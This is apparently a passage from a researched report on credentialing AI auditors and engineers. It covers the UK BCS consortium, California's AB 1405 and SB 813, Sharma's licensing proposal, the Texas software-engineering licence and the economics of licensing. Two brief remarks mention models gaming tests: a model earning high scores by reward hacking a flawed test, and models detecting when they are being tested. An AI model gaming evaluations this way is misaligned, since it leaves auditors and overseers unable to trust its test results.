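It chose to begin with individuals. Process certification depends on technical standards, and many of those for AI are new or unfinished. A certificate could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and a firm might hesitate to improve a method for fear of losing its certificate. Process certification could also be slow and expensive. Under an older scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided not to apply. Accrediting firms would be difficult because their services differ so much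 and there are few standards to judge them by.

These are good reasons to delay the other two options, but they also apply in part to the first. People who examine auditors need agreement on what a good audit is just as much as people who examine audit methods. The government accepted some of this. It thought immediately setting up a regulated professional body and a professional standard "may be premature", and planned to write a code of ethics and a skills framework first. Auditing would probably be the first specialism to get a certificate, because it is more mature than the rest of AI assurance. The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for security staff.

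The British government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out which skills auditors need. They found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and the sector in which the system operates. People who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while people who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Auditors have to evaluate a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use.

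### What the BCS consortium has to produce

The UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* divides the work into five parts and sets a first-year task for each.

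| Part of the work | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills and knowledge that practitioners need |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
| Access to information | A statement of what auditors need to see |
| Data standards and links with other countries | Recommendations on standards and on recognition abroad |
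| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on whether to certify or register practitioners |

The skills framework should help auditors find more faults, and the code of ethics should make them more willing to report what they find. Auditors also need access, because even a skilled and honest auditor will miss a fault in data that the company won't show her. The roadmap distinguishes access to a system's inner workings from access to documents alone. Many AI assurance firms complain that they get too little access.

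Registration may not show that an auditor is skilled. BCS says a professional register is a likely way for people to show that they follow the code of ethics. A register built for that purpose could admit anyone who signs the code and accepts its disciplinary rules. Clients would then know that a registered auditor had agreed to the code, but not whether she could test a model. None of the first-year tasks is an exam, and the consortium still has to decide whether to have certification, registration or both.

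The consortium's first year ends around June 2027. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, wrote in its September 2026 post *One year on* that work on the code, the framework and the information map was underway. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* describes work on the government's roadmap in general as underway. Neither announces a finished document, so employers and course providers cannot yet use the framework.

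techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* lists three gaps that practitioners face: unclear job definitions, no career paths and no standard training. It expects certification to start with AI auditing. O'Sullivan's *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (2026) reports that BCS argued again in September 2026 that the AI industry must "professionalise" to give the public confidence that the technology is safe. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, Sharron Gunn, chief executive of BCS and vice-chair of the consortium, described the consortium's duty as creating a profession that is proud to follow a code.

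BCS has an interest in the result. It called for registration of AI assurance professionals before the government asked it to lead the consortium, and it would be an obvious candidate to run a register and collect the fees. Its position resembles that of the interviewees who thought their own organisations were best placed to certify. The other founding members provide some balance. They include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which published the interview study. The other two are independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall.

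The founding members know a great deal about standards, measurement and professional bodies, but they do not include METR, Apollo Research or the government's AI Security Institute, all of which test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. The consortium may hear from such organisations through its observers, whom BCS doesn't name. Without help from those organisations, the framework is likely to describe audits of hiring software and medical tools better than tests of the most capable models.

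### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), and CIO Dive says it creates a state registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations" (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) and sets out how these outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Before these laws, companies could commission independent tests, but the state kept no list of the people who carried them out.

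An analysis of an early version of AB 1405 for the California State Assembly defines an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, or corporation" that assesses a system on behalf of someone else. A state agency would enrol auditors through its website and set the fees. The rules would apply to audits that a state law requires an independent auditor to carry out, so the number of auditors affected would depend on how many such laws California passed.

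Under that definition, a firm could enrol in its own name. A client would find the firm on the list but might learn nothing about the employee who did the work, who could be a new hire. Britain's plan, by contrast, begins with individuals.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) summarises the bill as an enrolment process with "certain minimum standards" for audits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), on a version from three months later, adds that members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Neither summary mentions an exam, a required qualification or minimum experience. On that evidence, the 2025 bill would have required auditors to identify themselves and follow rules of conduct, but not to prove their skill first.

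Lawmakers continued to change the bill, and its title now refers to "registration" instead of "enrollment". The final law may therefore require more than the 2025 versions did, though the new word alone doesn't establish that. Until clients know what the state requires for entry, they should treat an entry on the register as showing only who the auditor is and where to complain. The complaints channel could still improve audits by making dishonest reports riskier, even if it doesn't help auditors find faults.

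SB 813 comes closer to a test of competence. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, written before it became law, defines an independent verification organisation as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated "as having demonstrated expertise". The state would therefore have two tiers of AI auditor. A client could use any registered auditor for some purposes and choose a designated one when she wanted evidence of skill.

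The same analysis describes two kinds of audit. One checks whether a system complies with state law, and the other assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". The bill also provided for a state commission on AI standards and safety. The second kind of audit is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers, but it depends on a standard that someone has to write. How the agency judges expertise will matter even more than the standard. It could ask for past audits, watch a team test a model with known faults, or simply accept a list of staff and their degrees.

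The project had changed a great deal since 2025. In an earlier version Groves and colleagues describe, the state's attorney general would have certified "multi-stakeholder regulatory organisations" to assess AI systems. In the version the Assembly analysed, the state judged auditors' expertise instead of handing part of its regulatory role to private organisations.

Supporters argued that the two laws would work together. The Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, called them a "thoughtful and durable framework" for AI safety and accountability. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who sponsored SB 813, said AI models need more oversight as the public learns about the technology's possible risks to humanity, according to CIO Dive. Neither argument is evidence that registered auditors would do better work than unregistered ones. AB 1405 had little opposition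 in committee, where senators approved the 2025 version 11–1 and 11–2.

The agency responsible for the register expected to spend between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee. If 200 auditors enrolled and their fees had to cover the full amount, each would pay between $25,000 and $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might not. The committee also listed the state's general budget as a source of money, so the fees may not have to cover the whole cost.

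The table compares what each scheme checks. The entries for California rest on the legislative analyses and CIO Dive's account of the laws.

| Scheme | Who has to qualify | Check on independence | Check on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Auditors of hiring tools | No role in the tool and no financial interest | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | Auditors of very large platforms and search engines | Limits on other work for the same platform | "Proven expertise", with no set certificate |
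| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Yes | Accreditation body checks the certification body |
| British consortium | Individuals, voluntarily | Code of ethics, in preparation | Skills framework in preparation, but no exam planned for the first year |
| California, AB 1405 | Registered people and firms | Standards set by law | None mentioned in the 2025 summaries |
| California, SB 813 | Auditors with the state's designation | Rules for auditors apply | "Demonstrated expertise" |

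No scheme in the table requires an individual auditor to pass an exam. All of them address independence, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is worthwhile. But in New York, Britain and probably California, the employer or AI company can still choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement under which Gujarat's auditors most often gave false reports. A public body could assign auditors from its register at random and re-test a sample of their work, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat. This would also produce evidence about competence, since the public body could compare each auditor's findings with the re-test results.

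### How a skills framework becomes a syllabus

A framework for auditors will probably affect courses long before any law mentions them. The UK government plans to use the consortium's framework to identify existing courses and decide whether to fund more. A certifying body would base its exam on the same document. Course providers would advertise that they cover the framework, and students would ask why if a provider didn't. The list of job skills would by then have become a syllabus, although the people who wrote it may never have considered how to teach it.

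The wording of each entry in the framework affects how providers teach and assess auditors. If an entry requires that an auditor "understands the limits of model evaluations", a provider can satisfy it with a lecture and a quiz. If it requires that an auditor "can judge whether a set of test results supports a developer's claim", the provider has to give students real results and mark their reasoning. In the CS2023 guidelines for computing degrees, the first wording corresponds to "explain" and the second to "evaluate". The second is more useful to clients, but it is much harder to mark because specialists may disagree about what the results show.

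A framework could also broaden AI safety courses. The research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors must evaluate a system's effects on society, and the interviewees asked for legal knowledge. To prepare students to become auditors, a technical course such as BlueDot's or ARENA would have to add these subjects or send students elsewhere for them.

The framework could also narrow courses. None of the three agreed areas of expertise explicitly requires an auditor to know how a model might acquire unintended goals, though technical knowledge, read broadly, could include it. If the framework omits the subject, a provider with 30 hours to fill may cut it to make room for regulation. An auditor who has never heard of reward hacking may accept a high test score that an advanced model earned by exploiting a flaw in the test.

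Modular certification is one way around this. Groves and colleagues suggest that universities could offer specialised modules, for example on evaluating AI systems for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Future auditors of hiring tools could take a short unit on advanced models and a long one on discrimination law, while people who want to test advanced models would do the reverse. ARENA's week on building tests for models could be part of a technical track, though participants would still need to learn how to deal with a client who withholds information.

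The consortium could limit unintended effects on teaching by testing its draft framework on courses before publishing the final version. It could ask three or four providers to compare the draft with their current material and report what they would add, what they would cut, and which skills they could not assess. This would take each provider a few days. It would also give organisations that teach AI safety, which are not among the founding members, a say in a document that may determine much of what they teach.

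## Licensing the people who build AI systems

California's new laws cover people who audit AI systems, usually ones that someone else has built. Builders need no degree, exam or licence in the United States. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that only licensed engineers should build AI products for sale, just as only licensed doctors may treat patients.

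### Sharma's proposal

Sharma thinks AI causes harm mainly because engineers don't know how to build better systems, or because their employers tell them not to. In her view, regulators are too slow and know too little to prescribe good engineering, and most victims can't prove in court what went wrong. She would therefore have engineers regulate one another, with legal backing.

Engineers would study at an accredited university and then need a licence from a new federal board. AI degrees would have to cover safety, security and ethics. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) lists questions for the board to settle, such as whether to hold an exam and whether licences should expire. The board and engineers' associations would write a code of conduct and detailed technical guidelines. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke them, for example by failing to check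 training data for bias. Penalties would range from retraining to loss of the licence.

People harmed by an AI product could also sue the individual engineer for malpractice. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that an industry's usual practice is careless. In a malpractice case, the jury has to judge a professional by what competent members of the profession do, as expert witnesses describe it. Sharma argues that malpractice liability would protect careful engineers as well as expose careless ones.

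The licence would not cover academic research or contributions to open-source software. Sharma compares AI researchers to physicians who study new treatments in a laboratory but don't treat patients. But this would exempt some of the work that most worries AI safety researchers, since a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, or when its developer gives it away. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with her suggestion that the profession could forbid the open release of very capable models.

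According to Sharma, the legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should judge AI engineers by a professional standard, because the field is young and has not agreed on its methods. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, since doing so would force the field to mature.

Sharma's paper came up at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, also compared AI engineers to doctors. An oath alone is much weaker than a licence, because it doesn't test anyone's skill and nobody loses a livelihood for breaking it. AI companies have also supported licences for AI systems themselves. Sharma objects that large companies can afford to comply with these and small ones can't,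 whereas an engineer could take a personal licence to a new firm.

### Can engineers foresee harm?

A licence can prevent only harm an engineer could have foreseen. Sharma's best example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and one review found that none of 62 models for reading chest scans was fit for clinical use. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers trained and tested the tools. A competent engineer should have avoided those errors, and an exam could test whether candidates recognise them.

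General-purpose models are harder to predict. Unlike the developer of a chest-scan tool, a chatbot's developer doesn't know who will use it or for what, and Sharma expects users to try it on tasks it does badly. Some behaviour also surprises specialists. Before researchers reported emergent misalignment, the effect Harvard's applicants had to reproduce, a tribunal could hardly have blamed an engineer for missing it. Now that it is well known, a board could reasonably expect engineers to test for it.

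### Can they refuse their employers?

Sharma's plan also depends on engineers refusing bad orders. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean careless treatment, because the doctor would risk a malpractice claim. Under a licensing law, an AI engineer could refuse to skip safety tests on the same grounds, and her employer couldn't replace her with someone unlicensed.

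If a licensed engineer refuses to approve an unsafe release, the company could ask another. Suppose 20 engineers at a company have the authority to approve a release, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing an unsafe one. If they decide independently, the probability that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the company will usually find someone to sign. If fear of losing their licences raised each engineer's chance of refusing to 99 percent, the probability that all 20 refuse would rise to about 82 percent.

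Refusal therefore works only if engineers expect to be punished for signing. Medicine gives little reassurance that they would be, because medical boards, as Sharma accepts, lack staff and money. The public often considers their discipline "too slow, too secret, too soft", in the words of a critic she quotes. She recommends generous funding, more members from outside the profession, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

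### Are there standards to judge them by?

Standards already exist for gross errors. For example, Sharma says an engineer shouldn't train a model on house prices in Seattle and use it to value homes in Oaxaca, Mexico. She also points to tests for bias and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. But she calls existing guidelines "threadbare" compared with the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which thousands of experts spent six years producing. AI safety methods change so quickly that six years is a long time in the field.

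Some engineering decisions have no correct technical answer. Sharma discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates, but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program labels 50 people in the first group "high risk", and 30 of them reoffend. It gives 20 people in the second group the same label, and 12 of them reoffend. The label is right 60 percent of the time in both groups. But the program wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 40 percent, and 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10 percent. When groups reoffend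 at different rates, an imperfect program can't make both measures equal across the groups without missing a larger share of the reoffenders in one group than in the other.

A board could require engineers to understand this conflict and disclose their choice, but it could not settle by technical means which error is worse. Sharma accepts that this is an ethical question.

Weak agreement also makes malpractice hard to prove. Under the professional standard, an engineer who takes a minority approach is not liable if responsible experts support it. In a young field with many competing approaches, defence lawyers will often find such experts. Lawsuits would therefore succeed more easily over errors like those in the COVID-19 tools than over failures of the most advanced models.

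### Software engineering in Texas

Software engineers had a similar argument a generation earlier. Almost every American state restricts who may use the title "engineer", and by the 1990s many programmers were using it. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers made software engineering a discipline in which it could issue licences. A viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, predicted that licensing would probably spread to most of the country. It urged computing specialists to take part, because otherwise electrical engineers might write the rules.

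Two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, agreed to help write the exam. They were also working on the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK), a list of what software engineers should know.

ACM soon changed its mind. In March 1999 it appointed a panel, which asked the Texas board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers and was told, "To assure the public safety." According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, the panel concluded that no test could assure public safety, because software had no equivalent of the building codes that structural engineers can check a design against. Some panel members hoped that licensing would help the field to mature, as Sharma now argues, but most feared that ACM's involvement would persuade people that engineers already knew how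 to make software safe.

ACM's governing council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as "premature". In June 2000 ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee was concentrating too much on licences. It said in Communications of the ACM that people would take a licence as an authoritative assurance that the holder could produce reliable systems, and that the field knew too little to give that assurance.

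A second ACM group, led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, considered software whose failure could kill people. The group unanimously opposed licensing, as Knight and Leveson explained in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM). Nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for companies, so the requirement would have applied to almost no one who wrote such software. Candidates would also have had to pass an eight-hour exam that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. SWEBOK, the obvious basis for a better exam, explicitly excluded the special knowledge that safety-critical software requires.

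Four years after the Texas decision, two professors at Rice University in Houston reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Communications of the ACM) that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it, but they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

### The exam that closed

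The next attempt was a national exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the American engineering exams, approved it after ten licensing boards sent letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and two other engineering organisations as having helped to develop the exam, but does not list ACM.

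Candidates first sat the exam in 2013. The first five sittings attracted 81 people, about 16 each, and only 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Its committee considered the low numbers and the prospects for raising them, and NCEES withdrew the exam after April 2019.

Most software engineers worked for companies and could do their jobs without a licence, so they had little reason to take the exam. The low numbers therefore don't show that it was bad at measuring competence. Support for the exam came from licensing boards, and hardly any of the engineers it was meant for wanted it.

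SWEBOK is still published, although the exam has ended. The IEEE Computer Society released editions in 2004 and 2014, then a fourth version, *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* (2024), which it revised slightly in September 2025 and offers for free. A body of knowledge can therefore be useful to teachers and employers without a licence attached. But a list that gets a major revision about once a decade would suit only the most stable parts of AI safety.

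### Which objections apply to AI

| Objection to licensing software engineers | Does it apply to AI engineers? |
|---|---|
| The exam covers irrelevant subjects | No, because a new board could write its own exam |
| Company employees are exempt | Not under Sharma's plan, though lawmakers could add an exemption |
| Engineers need a licence in each state | No, if the licence is federal |
| The field has no agreed body of knowledge for dangerous systems | Yes, especially on how to make advanced models safe |
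| Examiners take about three years to update an exam | Yes, and AI methods change faster |
| Multiple-choice questions can't test the necessary skill | Yes, unless the board also marks practical work |
| Many people contribute to one system | Yes |
| No exam can assure public safety | Yes, but the same is true of medicine |

Sharma's plan answers the objections about exam subjects, exemptions and state boundaries, which came from American engineering law and not from the nature of software. The objection about public safety sets too high a standard, since a licence can reduce danger without removing it. The other four objections are stronger. Practical exams would test skill better, but NCEES had switched to multiple-choice questions because candidates who failed brought legal challenges over subjective marking.

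Knight and Leveson also disagree with Sharma about the effects of malpractice law. They agree that American courts have refused to treat software errors as malpractice partly because programmers have no licence. Sharma wants licensing to change this, and expects employers to pay for insurance and become more cautious. Knight and Leveson warned that premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year, and that jurors and insurers would gradually decide what counted as good engineering. Sharma replies that malpractice law makes juries defer to experts. That protection depends on experts agreeing with each other, and they agree less about AI than about surgery, so the warning has more force for AI.

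### How a minimum standard can help buyers

Licensing has an economic rationale that doesn't depend on lawsuits. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) analyzes markets in which buyers can't tell good practitioners from bad. Buyers pay everyone a price based on average quality. The best practitioners can earn more elsewhere, so they leave, which lowers the average and then the price.

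An invented example, based on the blog Healthcare Economist's explanation of Leland's model, shows how a minimum standard changes this. Suppose 100 people could do a job, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each could earn $1,000 a year elsewhere per point of quality, so a person of quality 90 could earn $90,000. Buyers will pay $40,000, plus $2,000 per point of average quality, minus $1,000 for every person already doing the job, because extra workers are worth less to them.

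Without a licence, the price settles at $40,000. Only the 40 weakest people accept it, and their average quality is 20. The table shows what happens if the law excludes everyone below a minimum quality. Buyers gain when they pay less than the service is worth to them, and practitioners gain when they earn more than they could elsewhere.

| Minimum quality | People at work | Average quality | Pay | Buyers' gain | Practitioners' gain | Total gain |
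|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | $40,000 | $0.80m | $0.80m | $1.60m |
| 30 | 70 | 65 | $100,000 | $2.45m | $2.45m | $4.90m |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | $140,000 | $1.25m | $3.25m | $4.50m |
| 80 | 20 | 90 | $200,000 | $0.20m | $2.20m | $2.40m |

A minimum of 30 triples the total gain, because it removes the weakest people and raises pay enough to attract the best. But practitioners would prefer a minimum of 50, which makes them scarcer and raises their pay by 40 percent, while buyers lose about half their gain. This is Leland's other result, that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, and it is a good reason for Sharma to put as many outsiders as practising engineers on her board.

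The benefit of licensing depends on the model's assumptions. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, showed that licensing isn't always desirable if better practitioners have lower opportunity costs instead of higher ones. He also found that requiring education rather than quality itself may or may not help. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen found a less favourable result for skilled professions, the opposite of what Berk had expected (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018). When demand is high and few people have the skill, excluding unskilled practitioners mainly reduces competition, so skilled practitioners charge more and consumers are worse off. AI engineering currently meets both conditions.

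Leland's buyers also differ from the companies that hire AI engineers. The Rice professors pointed out that corporations can distinguish professionals from charlatans, and AI employers already use work tests to do so. The public can't judge the engineering, but mostly doesn't hire engineers. A better economic argument for licensing AI engineers is that a company bears only part of the harm its products cause, so it spends too little on preventing it. A licence would help only if it made engineers more careful than their employers wanted. An exam that only excluded weak engineers would duplicate what employers already do.

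### Evidence on pay and quality

Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed American workers for *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013). Licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without a licence, while government certification had a much smaller effect. The survey can't show how much of the difference came from scarcity and how much from unmeasured skills. If an AI licence had the same effect, a start-up with ten engineers on $300,000 each would pay an extra $540,000 a year. That would work against Sharma's hope that licences will help small firms compete with large ones.

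The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Midwives could learn well-understood practices, such as keeping their hands and instruments clean, and one midwife was usually responsible for a birth. Developers of advanced AI have fewer proven practices to learn, and they share responsibility with many colleagues.

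In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. Customers paid much more attention to reviews and prices than to whether a worker had a licence. States with stricter licensing had less competition and higher prices, but customers there were no more satisfied. But customer ratings are a poor measure of rare disasters, since a customer may be satisfied with wiring that later starts a fire, so the study is better evidence about everyday quality than about safety.

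Sharma argues that critics of licensing lack strong evidence, and notes that even the harshest of them think some licences are worthwhile. The midwifery study supports her second point. It also suggests which AI engineers a government might license first. People who build diagnostic tools for hospitals have a defined task and known errors to avoid, so licensing them would be more likely to work than licensing everybody who trains a model.

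### What a licence would require of universities

Knight and Leveson describe the usual American route to an engineering licence, in which a candidate earns an accredited four-year degree, passes the fundamentals exam, gains four years' experience, passes a second exam and supplies references from licensed engineers. NCEES would add a subject to the specialised part of the fundamentals exam only if at least 100 accredited departments taught it. Muzny and colleagues found fewer than 100 AI majors, and ABET's criteria for AI degrees have not yet taken effect. A board that copied this route would wait years for its first candidates.

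The board could instead accept other degrees and practical experience. Otherwise it would exclude many capable people. Knight and Leveson noted that competent software engineers often had no degree in computer science, and a graduate of ARENA's five-week course might know more about testing models than someone with an accredited degree. The board could count such courses towards renewing a licence, but providers would then be tempted to teach whatever earned credit.

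Sharma wants the licence to make safety, security and ethics compulsory in AI degrees, and writes that very few require them now. More than a third of the AI majors that Muzny and colleagues analysed already had a compulsory ethics course, so the gap may be smaller than she thinks, at least for ethics. According to the Rice professors, pressure from accreditors had led their university to require more engineering hours and fewer of everything else. Too many graduates had trouble explaining their ideas, and knew less than their teachers wanted about social and ethical questions. A licensing board that added technical requirements every few years could crowd out the subjects Sharma wants to add.

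Courses for future safety researchers would change less, because research is exempt. But many researchers at AI companies work on methods that go into products, and the board would have to decide when they needed a licence. Cautious universities might prepare all their AI students for the exam, in case they wanted a licence later. The Rice professors feared this in 1998, but it didn't happen because hardly anyone needed the Texas licence. It would be much more likely if Sharma's licence became compulsory.

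### Teams, borders and AI agents

Knight and Leveson asked who on a software project would need a licence, since designers, programmers, testers and managers all affect the software's safety. Sharma would let the board decide which tasks count as AI engineering. She also suggests that the person who gives final approval should be responsible for the whole product, from its training data to its red-teaming.

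Her model is the response to the 1981 collapse of a walkway in Kansas City's Hyatt Regency hotel, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change and assumed that a colleague would check it. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for every part of it. The engineers responsible for the collapse already held licences, which had not prevented it but made it possible to hold someone to account.

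An engineer who seals a building's design can check the drawings and recalculate the loads. Nobody can yet check a large model this way, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that developers can't fully interpret. An engineer who approved a model would have to rely on tests, which some models can detect. She could confirm that her team had followed the guidelines, but not that the model was safe.

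National borders limit any licence. A federal one would at least spare engineers from paying $80 to $200 a year in every state where they practise, or $4,000 to $10,000 a year for all 50. But it couldn't stop an unlicensed engineer abroad from building a model. Congress could require a licensed person to approve any AI product sold in the United States, including foreign ones. That would cover companies that want American customers, but not developers who post a model online for anyone to download.

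An AI agent that writes code can't hold a licence, so the engineer who approves its work would have to answer for it. If she can carefully check 200 lines of code an hour, a program of 10,000 lines will take her 50 hours, and the agent may finish another long before then. She could read everything and lose most of the time the agent had saved, or check a sample and risk missing errors. The profession would need a rule on how much checking is enough. Without one, courts would judge malpractice by what most engineers did, and if most of them barely read the agent's code, an engineer who did the same would meet the standard.

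## The risks of setting qualifications in a young and contested field

ACM opposed licences for software engineers in 1999, calling them premature. People can make the same objection to a voluntary certificate in AI safety. A premature qualification may teach outdated methods, suggest that experts agree when they don't, or exclude capable people. It may also let a few organisations decide what competence means, and lead the public to trust work that is no safer than before. Waiting has risks too, because employers will rely on whatever certificates exist. Specialists in cybersecurity and clinical ethics have already faced this choice, and their experience gives some idea of how serious each risk is.

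### Content that goes out of date

Suppose experts take 18 months to agree on an exam's content, candidates sit the same version for three years, and those who pass can rely on the result for three more years before renewing it. An employer may then be relying on decisions that experts began making seven and a half years earlier. If 2 percent of the remaining valid content goes out of date each year, 86 percent will still be valid by then, but at 30 percent a year only 7 percent will be. The lower rate might apply to old arguments about why different systems could seek the same means, and the higher rate to methods for testing the newest models.

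These rates are invented, but parts of AI safety do change quickly. ARENA's staff say techniques can become obsolete within months, and the *International AI Safety Report* dropped four topics between its first two editions.

The US National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) warns that a standard can be out of date by the time people agree on it (obsolescence) and can discourage people from learning anything further (ossification). It suggests concentrating on fundamental concepts, dividing the field into narrow specialisms, updating the content faster, and requiring holders to renew their certificates.

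An exam on fundamentals stays valid for longer but is weak evidence of whether someone can use current methods. Updating an exam often keeps it useful but leaves less time to try out new questions. A certifying body could avoid part of this problem by giving candidates an unfamiliar model, a guide to current testing methods and a few hours to work. The guide could change every year, but choosing a suitable method and interpreting the results would remain much the same skill.

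### Why cybersecurity was not ready in 2013

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the 2013 study to find out whether cybersecurity was ready to become a profession. A committee of eight concluded that the work required specialised knowledge and advanced training but had not yet settled into distinct professions. Technology and threats were changing too fast to risk the rigid rules that usually come with professional status. Employers were also short of workers, and new entry requirements could have made this worse.

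In the report's final chapter, *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, the committee set out two criteria for other decision-makers. An occupation should have well-defined characteristics, and there should be credible evidence of a problem with its workforce.

An occupation is readier for a credential if it has stable knowledge and skills, clear boundaries with other jobs, a career ladder, and agreed ethical standards. It needn't have all four, but the more it has, the readier it is. Supporters of a credential should also explain how it would fix each problem with the workforce, such as poor skills, doubts about practitioners' legitimacy, or a lack of accountability. An exam, for example, might address poor skills but do nothing about accountability.

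Even when an occupation meets both criteria, the benefits of setting qualifications must outweigh the drawbacks. The committee asked whether the gains would outweigh the loss of people who can't or won't qualify, whether better information about candidates would outweigh false certainty about them, and whether agreed standards would be worth the risk that they become outdated and hard to change.

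Only digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers and phones, had a compelling and widely accepted case for formal qualifications. When the results are for use in court, law and procedure define the work narrowly, and examiners can be certified and periodically re-examined as accepted techniques change. Some agencies that employed examiners still did not want outside certification. The committee thought it too early for licences in cybersecurity as a whole, because the field's engineering methods were less reliable than those of licensed branches of engineering.

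The National Research Council committee based this judgement mainly on testimony from three workshops, where it "heard almost every imaginable point of view", and it did not examine ways of assessing performance. Salve Regina University's *Professionalizing Cybersecurity* reaches a different conclusion. It blames a decentralised approach to developing the workforce and proposes a national association, similar to the American Medical Association, to set standards and prescribe training. Like Sharma's argument for AI engineers, this proposal assumes that a professional body can create the stability that the committee wanted to see first.

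The committee thought that separate requirements for every role would be too narrow, and one set for a whole field too broad. A single "AI safety professional" certificate would have the second problem. The committee also suggested that encouraging certification, rather than requiring it, might improve quality over time without immediately reducing the supply of workers.

### Examining people in a field without agreed answers

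A pass mark implies that the right answers are known. Students may learn the view an exam tests as settled fact, and outsiders may assume that experts accept it. Clinical ethics is a hard test case because its practitioners disagree about questions that can decide whether a patient lives.

Clinical ethics consultants help patients, families and hospital staff who are uncertain or in conflict about a moral question. *Domains of quality for clinical ethics case consultation* reports that a 1983 study found ethics committees in only 1 percent of American hospitals, but that more than 90 percent had one by 1998. The committees spread partly because the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, required them in 1992 to have some mechanism for dealing with ethical dilemmas.

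*Conceptualizing and Fostering the Quality of CES Through a Dutch National Network* describes how the first American standards for ethics consultation came about. Twenty-one scholars held six three-day meetings over two years, invited comments from other bioethicists, and in 1998 published core competencies covering the knowledge, skills and personal attributes needed to conduct a consultation. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities later revised them after another round of public comment.

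Suppose a man's children want doctors to keep him on a ventilator, but he once told his wife that he would refuse one. Consultants may disagree about what the hospital should do but still agree that a competent consultant would find out exactly what he said, establish who may legally decide for him, and hear from everyone involved. An examiner can test whether candidates know to take these steps without settling the moral question.

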